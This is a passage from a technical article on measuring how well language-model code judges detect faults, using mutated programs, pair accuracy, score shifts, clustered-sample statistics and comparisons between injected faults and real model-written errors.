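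$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{\text{tasks where the judge accepts the reference and rejects the mutant}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

If the false acceptance rate is $a$ and the false rejection rate is $r$, pair accuracy is at most $1-\max(a,r)$, when the two kinds of error overlap on the same tasks as much as possible. It is at least $\max(0,\,1-a-r)$, when they overlap as little as possible. On the 114 pairs of Verilog designs that Mahmud kept after his audit, GPT-4.1 accepted 2 buggy designs and rejected 67 correct ones. It judged 69.7% of the designs correctly but was right about both designs in only 46 pairs, a pair accuracy of 40.4%.

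An experimenter can also make the judge choose between the two programs. If the judge gives each program a score $s$, the measure is

$$C = P(s_{\text{ref}} > s_{\text{mut}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{ref}} = s_{\text{mut}})$$

A prompted judge can instead read both programs and name the correct one, but its answer can depend on their order. Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer on 20 of Mahmud's 114 pairs when he swapped the two designs, usually choosing whichever came first. The safest rule is to ask once in each order and count a pair as correct only if the judge is right both times. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right both times on 98% of pairs.

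However, a judge that sees a mutant next to its reference program can tell where the edit is, so it only has to decide which version of one expression is right. This is easier than judging a single program with no correct version to compare it with. Scoring the programs separately avoids this problem, but $C$ still doesn't depend on the cut-off. A judge that gives every reference program 0.95 and every mutant 0.94 has a perfect $C$, but would accept every mutant at any cut-off below 0.94.

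The last measure is the shift in score from the reference program to the mutant:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{mut}} - s_{\text{ref}}$$

Suppose a judge gives the running example's reference program 0.9, M1 (which sums the odd positions) 0.2, and M3 (which omits the check for odd values) 0.7. With a cut-off of 0.5, the judge rejects M1 and accepts M3. The shifts are −0.7 and −0.2, so the missing check in M3 lowered the score, but not by enough to change the verdict. M4, the equivalent mutant, should have a shift of zero.

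### The judge that always answers "incorrect"

A judge that rejects everything catches every mutant. The table gives the results of four imaginary judges. For the choice between two programs, a verdict of "correct" counts as a score of 1 and "incorrect" as a score of 0.

| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection | Pair accuracy | Choice, $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "incorrect" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
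| Always "correct" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Right 90% of the time on each kind of program, independently | 10% | 10% | 81% | 90% |

When mutants far outnumber reference programs, a judge that always answers "incorrect" can still have high overall accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues had 27,928 killed mutants from about 1,135 BigCodeBench tasks. On a test set of all these mutants and one reference program per task, that judge would have an accuracy of 96%.

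Some real judges come close to that behaviour. Jin and Chen's 2026 experiments also used MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks. When Llama 3.1 8B had to explain its verdicts, it accepted only 0.38% of the buggy programs but rejected 91.9% of the correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, accepted 6.57% of the buggy programs and rejected 58.5% of the correct ones with the plain yes-or-no prompt. A test on buggy programs alone would therefore rank Llama higher.

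The reasons given for rejecting correct programs suggest that a judge can also reject a mutant without identifying its bug. Jin and Chen found that 48.2% of these reasons were claims of faulty logic, often without an input that would show it, and 13.2% were claims of a boundary error, such as `<` where the code should have `<=`. A judge that often claims boundary errors will reject many mutants that do have a moved boundary, whether or not it has worked out which operator is right. The experimenter can check for this by counting how often the judge makes the same claim about the reference programs.

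A test with only correct programs has the opposite weakness. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, an earlier and shorter paper, measured how often models accepted correct solutions. One new prompt told the model to summarise what the program should do, describe what it does, and compare the two. GPT-4o's acceptance rate on HumanEval rose from 52.4% to 85.4%. That may be a real improvement, but a judge that accepts everything would score 100%, so the figures can't distinguish better judgment from leniency. (The 2026 paper reports a higher acceptance rate, 73.8%, for GPT-4o on HumanEval with a yes-or-no prompt, so results from the two papers shouldn't be combined.)

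Mahmud found the same imbalance in hardware review. Eleven of the 12 models he tested missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but they wrongly rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs. When rejecting correct designs, the models misapplied the rules of Verilog, invented requirements about timing or coding style, and objected to legal constructs from a newer version of the language.

The order of the verdict and the reasoning also affected false rejections. Mahmud normally asked for the verdict first and the reason second. In 15 responses, the model gave a verdict, worked through the design, and then reached the opposite conclusion. When he asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct designs. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, which may partly explain why requiring an explanation didn't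 help their judges. A false rejection rate applies only to the combination of model, prompt and output format that was tested.

A judge can also reject an incorrect program for the wrong reason. Mahmud used language models to check the explanations for 1,309 correct rejections, and a person reviewed every explanation that the models labelled false. About 94% named the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, rejecting 74% of the buggy designs but giving a correct explanation for only 41%. Mutants make this check easy because the tool records where it made each edit. The experimenter can ask the judge for the faulty line and compare the answer with the record, allowing for faults that a reader could reasonably place on another line.

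### An early test on mutants

Li and Shin (2024), in *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs*, were among the first to test language models in this way. They used HumanEval-X, which has HumanEval's tasks in six programming languages. They first asked the model whether the reference program matched its description, and showed it mutants of that program only if it answered yes. The score was the percentage of these mutants that the model classified as inconsistent with the description.

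They made 38,018 mutants by replacing arithmetic operators, relational operators and literal values, and by deleting statements. They then drew 100 at random for each mutation operator in each language, 2,400 in all, which gave the four mutation operators equal weight regardless of their natural frequencies.

GPT-4's scores ranged from 81.5 for relational operators to 90.3 for arithmetic operators. GPT-3.5 scored 51.3 on deleted statements and only 20.7 on changed literals. Both models are now very old, but the method is still used in various forms.

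Over-rejection can raise a judge's score even when the test uses only mutants of reference programs the judge has accepted. Suppose a model answers "inconsistent" at random 90% of the time, regardless of the code. It accepts 10% of the reference programs and catches 90% of their mutants, so its score is 90, about the same as GPT-4's on arithmetic. Starting from accepted programs still seems fair, since a judge that rejects the original can't show much by rejecting its mutants too.

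This makes one of Li and Shin's findings hard to interpret. When they added one worked example to the prompt, a faulty program with the answer "inconsistent", GPT-3.5's average score rose from 33.0 to 85.2. The example may have taught the model to look for small faults, or it may just have made that answer more likely. With the new prompt, GPT-3.5 rejected all 100 Rust mutants with changed arithmetic and all 100 with changed literals. If even a few of these were equivalent mutants, the model rejected correct programs too. Running the new prompt on the reference programs and reporting the false rejection rate would show which explanation is right.

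### Why a thousand mutants are not a thousand observations

Mutants of one program share a specification and nearly all of their code. A judge that misreads the task may get all of them wrong for the same reason, so a second mutant of the same program adds less information than a mutant of a new program.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives the size of the effect. Let $n$ be the total number of mutants, $m$ the number per task, and $\rho$ the correlation between the judge's results on two mutants of the same task. The mutants are worth about as much as

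$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0, every mutant counts in full. If it is 1, the judge gets either all of a task's mutants right or all of them wrong, and only the number of tasks matters.

The 27,928 mutants cover about 1,135 tasks, an average of about 24.6 per task. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, the denominator is about 8.1, and the mutants carry as much information as roughly 3,450 independent ones. If the judge's false acceptance rate were 10%, treating every mutant as independent would give a 95% interval of about ±0.35 percentage points. Accounting for the correlation widens the interval to about ±1 point. The true correlation could be higher or lower and will differ between judges, but an experimenter can estimate it from the results.

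The formula also shows how little is gained by making more mutants of the same programs:

| Mutants per task | Total over 1,135 tasks | Worth, in independent mutants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,135 | 1,135 |
| 5 | 5,675 | 2,580 |
| 24.6 | 27,928 | 3,450 |
| no limit | no limit | 3,783 |

Five mutants per task provide about three quarters of the information in the full set with a fifth of the judging. Past that point, new tasks add far more information than new mutants of the same tasks. The formula assumes that every task has the same number of mutants, so it understates the loss of information when a few long programs supply a large part of the set.

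The remedy is to resample by task when calculating the interval:

```
repeat 2,000 times:
    draw 1,135 tasks at random, with replacement
    take all the mutants of each task drawn
    calculate the false acceptance rate
report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 2,000 rates
```

If the procedure draws a task twice, that task's mutants count twice. Because the procedure draws whole tasks, the interval reflects the correlation without an estimate of $\rho$. To compare two judges, the experimenter should calculate both rates on the same draws and report an interval for the difference. The same procedure works for pair accuracy, $C$ and average shifts.

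### Four judges, 348 mutants and 207 harmless edits

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (Amin, Watanobe and colleagues, 2026) combined score shifts with a control for over-reaction. The programs came from a programming contest in Japan, from a parallel track for people using AI tools in which 15 participants made 517 submissions to 13 problems. The problems were new and the submissions are not public, so the judges are unlikely to have memorised solutions.

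The four judges were GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each read the problem statement and a program, and estimated the probability that the contest would accept it. The researchers started from the 134 accepted programs written in C++, C or Java and applied four operators, which they ordered by how hard they expected the fault to notice:

| Fault, subtlest first | Edit | Mutants |
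|---|---|---|
| Narrowed type | a 64-bit integer becomes a 32-bit one | 97 |
| Moved boundary | `<=` becomes `<`, or the reverse | 91 |
| Shortened loop | `i < n` becomes `i < n - 1` | 71 |
| Flipped arithmetic | `a + b` becomes `a - b` | 89 |

A program with a narrowed type still compiles and works unless some value exceeds about 2.1 billion. To notice the fault, a judge has to compare the type with the input limits in the problem statement. A program with a flipped arithmetic operator usually gives wrong answers on almost every input.

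The researchers also made 207 controls from the same 134 programs, using edits that leave the behaviour unchanged. In 73 they changed `i++` to `++i` in a loop header, where the two mean the same thing, and in the other 134 they inserted a comment. If a judge lowers its score as much for these controls as for the mutants, it is reacting to the change in the text and not to the fault.

The main analysis for each judge used only programs whose original version had received a score of 0.5 or higher from that judge. The separation score is the probability that a randomly chosen control has a higher shift than a randomly chosen mutant. Suppose two controls shift by 0 and −0.05, and two mutants by −0.6 and −0.02. The control has the higher shift in three of the four possible pairs, so the separation score is 0.75. A judge that doesn't distinguish the two groups has a separation score of 0.5.

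A "reaction" in the next table is a drop of more than 0.05. The severity gradient is the rank correlation between the fault's place in the list above and the size of the drop, so a positive value means that the drop tends to be larger for more visible faults. The last column is the probability that a submission the contest accepted gets a higher score than one it rejected.

| Judge | Separation score | Reactions to faults | Reactions to harmless edits | Severity gradient | Ranking of real submissions |
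|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 113 of 144 | 11 of 92 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.85 | 225 of 296 | 27 of 180 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.84 | 137 of 200 | 1 of 129 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 161 of 287 | 14 of 179 | 0.37 | 0.77 |

All four judges distinguished faults from harmless edits. Average drops were between 0.49 and 0.69 for the mutants and between 0.004 and 0.092 for the controls. The judges differed most on the narrowed type, with an average drop of 0.22 for Gemini and 0.40 to 0.45 for the others. The drops for flipped arithmetic were between 0.67 and 0.87.

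Claude hardly ever reacted to a harmless edit, while DeepSeek reacted to 15% of them. Rewriting `i++` as `++i` lowered DeepSeek's score by 0.124 on average and raised Claude's by 0.001. Some of these reactions may be random variation. When participants resubmitted identical code, the judges' scores changed even at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. Scoring each original program twice would show how much of the shift is unrelated to the edit.

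A judge can react to a mutant without rejecting it. A fall in score from 0.95 to 0.85 counts as a reaction, though most cut-offs would still accept the program. The judges' scores were also coarse, with between 8 and 31 distinct values, and Gemini gave exactly 1.00 to 181 of the 517 real submissions when its input also included the participants' chat logs. Scores this coarse may not show a slight drop in a judge's confidence.

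### Ranking submissions and noticing faults

Amin and colleagues conclude that ranking real submissions and reacting to an injected fault are separate abilities. DeepSeek ranked submissions best but had no clear lead in separating faults from harmless edits. Claude's and Gemini's intervals overlapped on ranking, but Claude was clearly better than Gemini at separating faults from harmless edits.

The ranking scores in the table come from runs that included chat logs, which the mutants did not have. Without the logs, Claude scored 0.62 on ranking and Gemini scored 0.73. Gemini's lead on ranking was therefore larger without logs, which makes its weaker result on mutants more surprising.

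Differences between the faults in the mutants and those in the contest submissions may partly explain this. Of the 359 submissions the contest rejected, 147 had exceeded the time limit. None of the four operators is designed to make a program too slow, so a judge could be good at estimating running time without scoring any better on the mutants. Four judges are too few to show how closely performance on mutants and performance on contest submissions are related in general, and Amin and colleagues don't calculate a correlation.

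Some of the study's labels may also be wrong. The contest's tests run only inside its own system, so the researchers labelled every mutant as faulty on the assumption that its edit had introduced a fault. In 35 mutants, the edit is in a guard condition (a check that skips or stops the work for certain inputs) and may have no effect on any permitted input. Such equivalent mutants can raise or lower the separation score, although the researchers argue that they can only lower it. A judge that rightly ignores one appears to miss a fault, but a judge that marks one down because the code looks odd gets credit for a false alarm.

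The separation scores rose to between 0.84 and 0.95 when only faults inside loops were counted, which excluded the guard conditions. This also excluded every narrowed type, the subtlest fault, so the cause of the rise is unclear.

The controls are also easy, because an added comment or a `++i` looks normal, whereas many mutants look slightly wrong. An equivalent mutant such as M4, with its unusual `>=`, would be a harder control. Each operator also changed only the first suitable place in the program, and in the debugging experiment with rewritten programs described earlier, models located early faults more easily than late ones.

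The analysis included only programs that the judge had accepted, so the set differed between judges. GPT-5.2 gave scores below 0.5 to 75 of the 134 programs labelled correct, a false rejection rate of 56%, and its separation score is based on the remaining 59. The other judges kept between 84 and 118 programs. With all the mutants included, DeepSeek came first with 0.82 and Gemini last with 0.74, so GPT-5.2's narrow lead depends on the restriction.

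The intervals are also probably too narrow. Amin and colleagues resampled by original program, which allows for the correlation between mutants of the same program. But the 134 programs solve at most 13 problems, and a judge that misreads a problem will misjudge many of its solutions. When the researchers resampled the 13 problems for the real submissions, the intervals became 1.76 times as wide on average. Widening the mutant intervals by the same factor would give about 0.69 to 0.81 for Gemini and 0.78 to 0.90 for Claude. These overlap, and the researchers call two judges different only when their intervals don't overlap. Claude may still be better at noticing faults, but 13 problems are too few to be confident about it.

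### Labels with more than two values

Amin and colleagues graded the faults by how visible they expected each one to be. *AXIOM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) grades whole programs by how much work they need before use. A program gets 5 if it needs nothing, 4 if it works but needs minor tidying, and 3 if it works but needs major restructuring. It gets 2 if a small repair would make it work, 1 if the repair would be extensive, and 0 if starting again would be quicker.

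In AXIOM, a language model makes the edits, although the paper's full title calls the method "rule-based perturbation". The researchers wrote 45 rules in ordinary language, each with the highest score a program could have after the edit. They applied up to five rules in a row to a good program, drawing one of four models at random to make each edit. The same rule can therefore produce different edits on different runs, unlike a mutation operator. The program's target score was the lowest limit among the rules applied. For a score of 0, the researchers paired a program with an unrelated task.

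Tests confirmed that programs with targets of 3 and 4 passed every test and that those with targets of 1 and 2 failed at least one. An expert then reviewed the scores and left 73% unchanged. The finished set has 1,962 programs in Python, C++ and Java, and exactly half of the programs work.

Wang and colleagues tried three judging methods with each of two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges ranked the programs fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.69, but they scored more harshly than the expert. Their average scores ranged from 1.16 to 1.96, while the expert's average was 2.45.

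The judges caught between 85% and 99% of the programs that didn't work. Their precision, the share of programs they called faulty that really were, was only 53% to 64%. Since half of the programs work, these figures imply false rejection rates between about 48% and 89%. The usual summary of precision and recall, the F1 score, hides much of this:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

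The six combinations of method and model scored between 68.9% and 76.0%. On this set, a judge that always answered "incorrect" would have 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 66.7%.

Graded labels can also test whether a judge can distinguish minor faults from serious ones, which "correct" and "incorrect" labels can't. Wang and colleagues tested whether judges could tell a small repair from a large one, using only programs whose faults the judge had correctly identified. None of the combinations did much better than guessing. The scores were also unstable. When Gemini judged the same Python programs five times with a single prompt, it gave the same score every time for only 60% of them. With a method in which the model could call tools and several simulated reviewers discussed the result, the figure fell to 38%.

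## How mutants compare with the errors that people and models make

A judge's score on mutants is useful only if it predicts how the judge will do on the incorrect programs that people and language models write. Software testers faced a similar question before code judges existed, because they use mutants in place of real faults to compare test suites. Their evidence is fairly favourable to mutants, but it comes from tests, which run the program. There is less evidence on judges, and it is less favourable.

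### Mutants and human faults

Andrews (2005) studied programs with known faults and large pools of test cases. On the data available at the time, mutants were similar to real faults. Faults that people had planted by hand differed from real ones and seemed harder to detect. Bugs that people invent may therefore be unrealistic, including those in benchmarks such as the hand-written buggy HumanEval solutions that Jin and Chen used.

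Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, asked whether test suites that detect mutants also detect real faults. They used 357 real faults from five open-source applications totalling 321,000 lines of code, with both developer-written and tool-generated test suites. Suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults. The correlation remained after the researchers controlled for code coverage, which matters because suites that run more of the program may detect more of both.

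Tools that learn to find bugs are closer to code judges, because they also read a program without running it. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) discusses detectors trained and tested on injected bugs. These detectors could be over 90% accurate on the test programs, but when they scanned real software, fewer than 10% of their warnings were right. The paper attributes the poor results on real software to a mismatch between the injected bugs and the real ones.

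Much of that fall could occur without any such mismatch, because real bugs are rare. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time on both buggy and correct functions, and one function in a hundred is buggy. Out of 10,000 functions, it flags 90 of the 100 buggy ones and 990 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only 8.3% of its warnings are right, even if the real bugs look exactly like the injected ones. To address the fall, He and colleagues trained detectors for three common kinds of bug on injected examples first and then on real ones, and they report good results on both their test set and current open-source code. Those results are somewhat better evidence of a mismatch, but the second stage of training may have taught the detectors how rare real bugs are as well as what they look like.

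*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021) made a similar comparison for fuzzers, tools that look for crashes by feeding a program many altered inputs. Eight fuzzers, run for about 733,000 hours of processor time, triggered 3,421 injected bugs but none of the 50 or so publicly reported bugs in the same software.

The zero is partly due to the set-up. Most of the reported bugs show up only with a memory checker that the experiment didn't use, and 17 of them need command-line options that the fuzzers never received. The locations of the bugs are more informative. In three of the programs, 172 of the 204 injected bugs were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour, because the injection tool places bugs along a path recorded from an earlier run of the program. In one of these programs, two of the reported bugs were at least two functions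 beyond such code.

Many of the injected bugs also crashed the program when four bytes of the input matched a fixed number stored in the program, a trigger that is rare in real bugs. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, found 15 of 861 injected bugs without help and 655 when Bundt and colleagues gave it a list of the program's constants. That list would help much less with finding real bugs, whose triggers usually depend on several parts of the input.

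### Why mutants can rank test suites and still be too easy for a judge

A researcher who compares test suites mainly needs to rank them correctly. Suppose three suites kill 60%, 75% and 90% of a program's mutants, and catch 40%, 55% and 70% of its real faults. The mutants are easier to detect, but both measures rank the suites in the same order. Someone evaluating a judge usually wants its false acceptance rate as well as its rank, because the rate determines how many faulty programs the judge will accept. If mutants are easier to catch than the faulty programs the judge will be given in use, the measured rate will be too low.

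Ranking judges by their results on mutants may also put them in the wrong order. If two programs always return the same results, every test suite kills both or neither, because tests check only what a program does. A judge may accept one and reject the other because it responds to the program's text.

HumanEval task 121, the running example, shows how this can happen. Ribeiro and colleagues reproduce the language model's failed attempt, which loops through every second position, starting at position 1, and adds each value for which `% 2 != 0`. Mutant M1 is the one-line reference program with its condition changed to `idx%2==1 and x%2==1`. The two tests for odd values are equivalent for whole numbers, so both programs add up the odd values at odd positions. They return the same sum for every permitted list, including 1, 6 and 334 on the task's three examples.

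M1 and the attempt look quite different to a reader. M1 differs from the reference program by a single character, so a judge that remembers the reference can catch M1 just by spotting a 1 in place of a 0. The attempt shares little with the reference beyond its first line, and nothing in it looks altered. To reject the attempt, a judge has to work out which positions the loop visits and compare them with the specification. A judge can also catch M1 this way.

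### Real faults and mutants on the same hardware designs

Mahmud's *RTLReviewBench* compared mutants with model errors on 42 hardware designs. Each design had a correct reference, a faulty version written by a language model, and a mutant of the reference. The model-written versions were failed attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder models at a public set of Verilog tasks. Each mutant had one edit, made by one of six operators. Both the mutants and the model-written versions compiled but failed in simulation. The judges saw one design at a time, with its specification.

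The table gives the number of faulty designs that each of the 12 judges accepted, calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Model errors missed, of 42 | Mutants missed, of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2 | 1 |
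| Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 1 |
| Total, of 504 | 28 (5.6%) | 9 (1.8%) |

Together, the judges missed about three times as many model errors as mutants. Ten of the 12 missed more model errors than mutants, GPT-4.1 missed one of each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one mutant and no model errors. Llama accounted for nearly a third of the missed model errors, but the other 11 judges still missed 19 model errors and 5 mutants out of 462.

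The false rejection rate hardly changed, at 22% with model errors and 21% with mutants, because both comparisons used the same 42 references as correct designs. Replacing model errors with mutants can affect only the false acceptance rate, but false rejections were the more common error for most of these judges.

Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier to detect because the edit changes one visible token, while a language model's fault is part of code that it generated to look right. Memorisation may also help. The references come from a public benchmark, and a judge that has memorised one can spot a one-token change more directly than a fault in an independently written design.

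The choice of mutation operators also matters. Mahmud's full set had 50 mutants, and the 12 judges made 10 misses in 600 judgments. Six of these were on mutants that swapped the branches of a conditional expression, changing `sel ? a : b` (give `a` if `sel` is true, otherwise `b`) to `sel ? b : a`. The judges missed these mutants 5% of the time, about the same as their rate for model errors in the matched comparison. They made no misses in 132 judgments of mutants with swapped logical operators. The 5% figure is rough because only ten mutants had swapped branches, but a set with more of them might have considerably narrowed the gap between mutants and model errors. Injected faults need not be easy for learned bug detectors either. Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs*, produced injected bugs that such detectors missed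 more often.

### How much the 42 designs can show

Mahmud reports that the gap between 28 and 9 is statistically significant (p < 0.001). However, his test treats the 504 pairs of judgments as independent, although they come from only 42 designs. If a model's error is hard to see, several judges will probably miss it. With 12 pairs per design and an assumed correlation of 0.3 between judges, the 504 pairs are equivalent to about 117 independent ones, by the formula given earlier for mutants of the same task.

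The totals also don't show how many designs the misses came from. Llama missed nine model errors, which came from at least nine designs, but its other 19 misses could all come from three. Resampling the 42 designs would show how much the result depends on a few of them. No single judge's accuracy changed significantly between the two conditions after Mahmud corrected for testing 12 judges.

The result depends on few designs, so wrong labels could matter more here than in a larger set. Mahmud had removed six designs labelled buggy that were equivalent to their references. If he had overlooked two more among the 42, and most of the judges had rightly accepted them, those two could account for the entire gap of 19 misses. That seems unlikely after his audit.

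All the designs are also short and written in Verilog, a hardware language. Verilog code can have faults that Python code doesn't, involving clocks and signal widths, so the balance between mutants and model errors may be different in Python.

Even if the gap is real, the more immediate problem in the table is that easy mutants can't separate good judges. Six judges missed no mutants, though they missed one to three model errors each. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which missed no model errors, did worse than all six on mutants. These differences are much too small to rank the judges in either column, but the mutants leave less room for a difference to appear.

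### A probe fitted on mutants

Ribeiro and colleagues tested using mutants to build a judge rather than to evaluate one. Their probes score a program by how far its hidden state extends along the direction from the average hidden state of incorrect programs to that of correct ones.

They fitted some probes on reference programs and their mutants, and others on reference programs and failed attempts by language models. In the same test, both kinds of probe scored four candidate programs for each task and succeeded if the correct one scored highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table gives success rates averaged over four language models and several ways of prompting them and reading their states.

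| Incorrect programs used to fit the probe | Tested on BigCodeBench | Tested on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts at the same benchmark's tasks | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| Failed attempts at MBPP tasks | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Mutants from the same benchmark | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| The same mutants, plus rewritten versions | 19.0% | 48.5% |
| Mutants from the other benchmark | 22.2% | 29.8% |

On BigCodeBench, the probe fitted on mutants did worse than guessing. Yet the same kind of probe had ranked the reference program above an unseen mutant in 83.3% of BigCodeBench pairs and 71.6% of HumanEval pairs.

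Those percentages are not directly comparable with the ones in the table, because choosing among four programs is harder than choosing between two. A simple bound helps. If the correct program beats each of three incorrect ones with probability $p$, it beats all three with probability at least

$$1 - 3(1-p)$$

For $p = 83.3\%$ the bound is about 50%, so a probe that handled model errors as well as it handled mutants would have succeeded on at least half of the BigCodeBench tasks. The actual probe succeeded on a fifth, which is a clear failure to transfer. For HumanEval, where $p = 71.6\%$, the bound is only about 15%. The observed 47.6% is well above that, so the HumanEval probe may have lost nothing in moving from mutants to model errors.

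Part of that failure comes from the choice of layer. A language model computes its hidden states in a series of layers, each of which gives a different direction, and the experimenter has to pick one. Ribeiro and colleagues picked the layer that best separated held-out mutant pairs, and the success rate was 19.6%. It rose to 32.9% when they used some of BigCodeBench's own candidate programs to pick the layer, and to 36.8% with the layer that did best on the test itself. The probe fitted on failed attempts reached 61.6%. So a better layer recovers some of the loss, but the direction itself is also worse.

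### Why the probe may not transfer

A reference program and its mutant are almost identical. Suppose a probe's score is the sum of two parts, one that depends on correctness and one that depends on the program's structure, such as its length, layout and algorithm. Let correctness add 1 to the score, and let structure add anything from −10 to 10. If the edit that creates the mutant leaves the structure part unchanged, the reference always scores exactly 1 higher. An incorrect program written independently has its own structure part. If every value from −10 to 10 is equally likely for each program, the correct one scores higher only about 55% of the time, because the difference in structure is usually larger than the 1 point that correctness adds.

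This simple model gives a result slightly above guessing, whereas the BigCodeBench result was below guessing. Program length may be one reason. Statement deletion, the most common edit on BigCodeBench, makes programs shorter, so a probe fitted on these mutants may have learned to favour longer programs. That preference would lower its result if the failed attempts are often longer than the correct program.

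Adding the rewritten mutants made almost no difference on either benchmark. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the mutants differ from failed attempts in kind, and that more variety in their wording doesn't make up for this. Using every available mutant instead of one per task didn't help either.

The comparison favours the probes fitted on failed attempts in one respect. Their fitting pairs matched a benchmark's reference program with a language model's attempt, so the probes may have partly learned to tell the two styles apart. That would help them in the test whenever the correct candidate was a reference program and the others came from a language model. Mutants keep the reference's style, so a probe fitted on them can't learn this difference. The gap between 56.7% and 19.6% may therefore overstate how much better failed attempts are for learning about correctness.

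The probes fitted on model attempts at MBPP tasks used neither tasks nor incorrect programs from the test benchmark. On HumanEval, the probes fitted on HumanEval mutants did slightly better than these MBPP probes, at 47.6% compared with 44.4%. On BigCodeBench, the MBPP probes did much better than those fitted on mutants. Mutants of the test benchmark's own tasks therefore seem to be as useful as model errors on other tasks for HumanEval, but not for BigCodeBench.

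The four language models were small by current standards, at seven or eight billion parameters, and results varied a lot between them. On HumanEval, the probes fitted on mutants succeeded on 37.8% of tasks with CodeLlama and 60.7% with Qwen2.5-Coder. All the tasks were single Python functions.

More importantly, the experiment shows that mutants can be poor data for fitting a probe, but this doesn't mean they are poor data for testing one. A prompted judge isn't fitted on mutants, so it can't fail in this way. Fitting a probe on failed attempts and testing it on mutants would be more relevant to evaluation, but Ribeiro and colleagues didn't run that test.

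### What kinds of errors models make

The mutants considered so far mostly represent one kind of model error, programs that run but do the wrong thing. *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (2025), a survey that combines earlier classifications, lists this group alongside three others: programs that break the rules of the language or are incomplete, programs that fail while running, and programs of poor quality. Few mutants fall into the other groups because mutation tools discard programs that don't compile, type checks block many edits that would cause a crash, and a poorly written program may still be correct.

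Leaving out programs with syntax errors probably excludes few of the errors that models make. The survey *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) cites a comparison of seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, in which syntax errors made up less than 10% of all errors, even with missing imports counted as syntax errors.

Leaving out crashes may cost more. The same survey cites a study of ChatGPT's programs in which illegal indexes and type mismatches were the most common semantic errors. Blocking edits that combine incompatible types removes many mutants of the latter kind. The resulting set then lacks a common kind of model error. (The models in these studies are old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes of this sort.)

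The mix of errors also depends on the model. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* classified 557 errors that six models made on HumanEval, and found that the models differed in the kinds of mistakes they made and where in the code they made them. No single mix of mutation operators can therefore match the errors of all models.

Some faults, such as a misread requirement, are hard to imitate with small edits, however they are mixed. A model that misunderstands the task may write a whole program for a slightly different task, with a structure, variable names and comments that all fit the misreading.

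A wrong algorithm is harder still. Suppose the task is to find the smallest number of coins that makes a given amount, and a model's program always takes the largest coin that fits. With coins worth 1, 3 and 4, it uses three coins to make 6 (4 + 1 + 1) when two 3s would do. Every line does what its author intended, and the program is right for many amounts and sets of coins. A correct program might build a table of the best answers for smaller amounts, and changing one operator or constant in it would not produce the faulty program. To catch the fault, a judge has to detect that the method itself doesn't always work.

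Models also miss special cases, sometimes because of the method they use. For example, a program can convert a number to binary by repeatedly dividing it by 2 and collecting the remainders until the number reaches 0. Given 0, this program returns an empty string unless it handles that case separately. If the reference program calls Python's built-in conversion, it handles 0 without extra code, so it has no special case for a mutation operator to delete. None of the 20 operators listed earlier would then produce a mutant that fails only on 0.

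### Errors that look right to a model

The incorrect programs that reach a judge have often already been filtered in some way. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and Jain (2024) studied what they call counterfeits, which are incorrect programs that a language model is fairly likely to write and that pass some weak tests.

Most of the tested models often classified counterfeits as correct. When asked what a counterfeit would do when run, they often predicted the behaviour of a correct program. They were also bad at repairing counterfeits, and often had a better chance of solving the task by starting again. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the current size of these effects is uncertain, but the wrong predictions suggest that a judge may fail by assuming that familiar-looking code does what such code normally does, without following the steps.

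Experimenters don't usually select mutants for either property. An edited line may be one that no language model is likely to write, and mutants that fail every test are kept along with those that fail only one. Choosing mutants that pass a few basic tests and fail a stricter set would remove part of the difference. M3 would qualify because it passes two of its task's three examples, while M1 fails all three. Selecting mutants this way makes the faults less obvious when the program runs, but it doesn't make the code look more natural.

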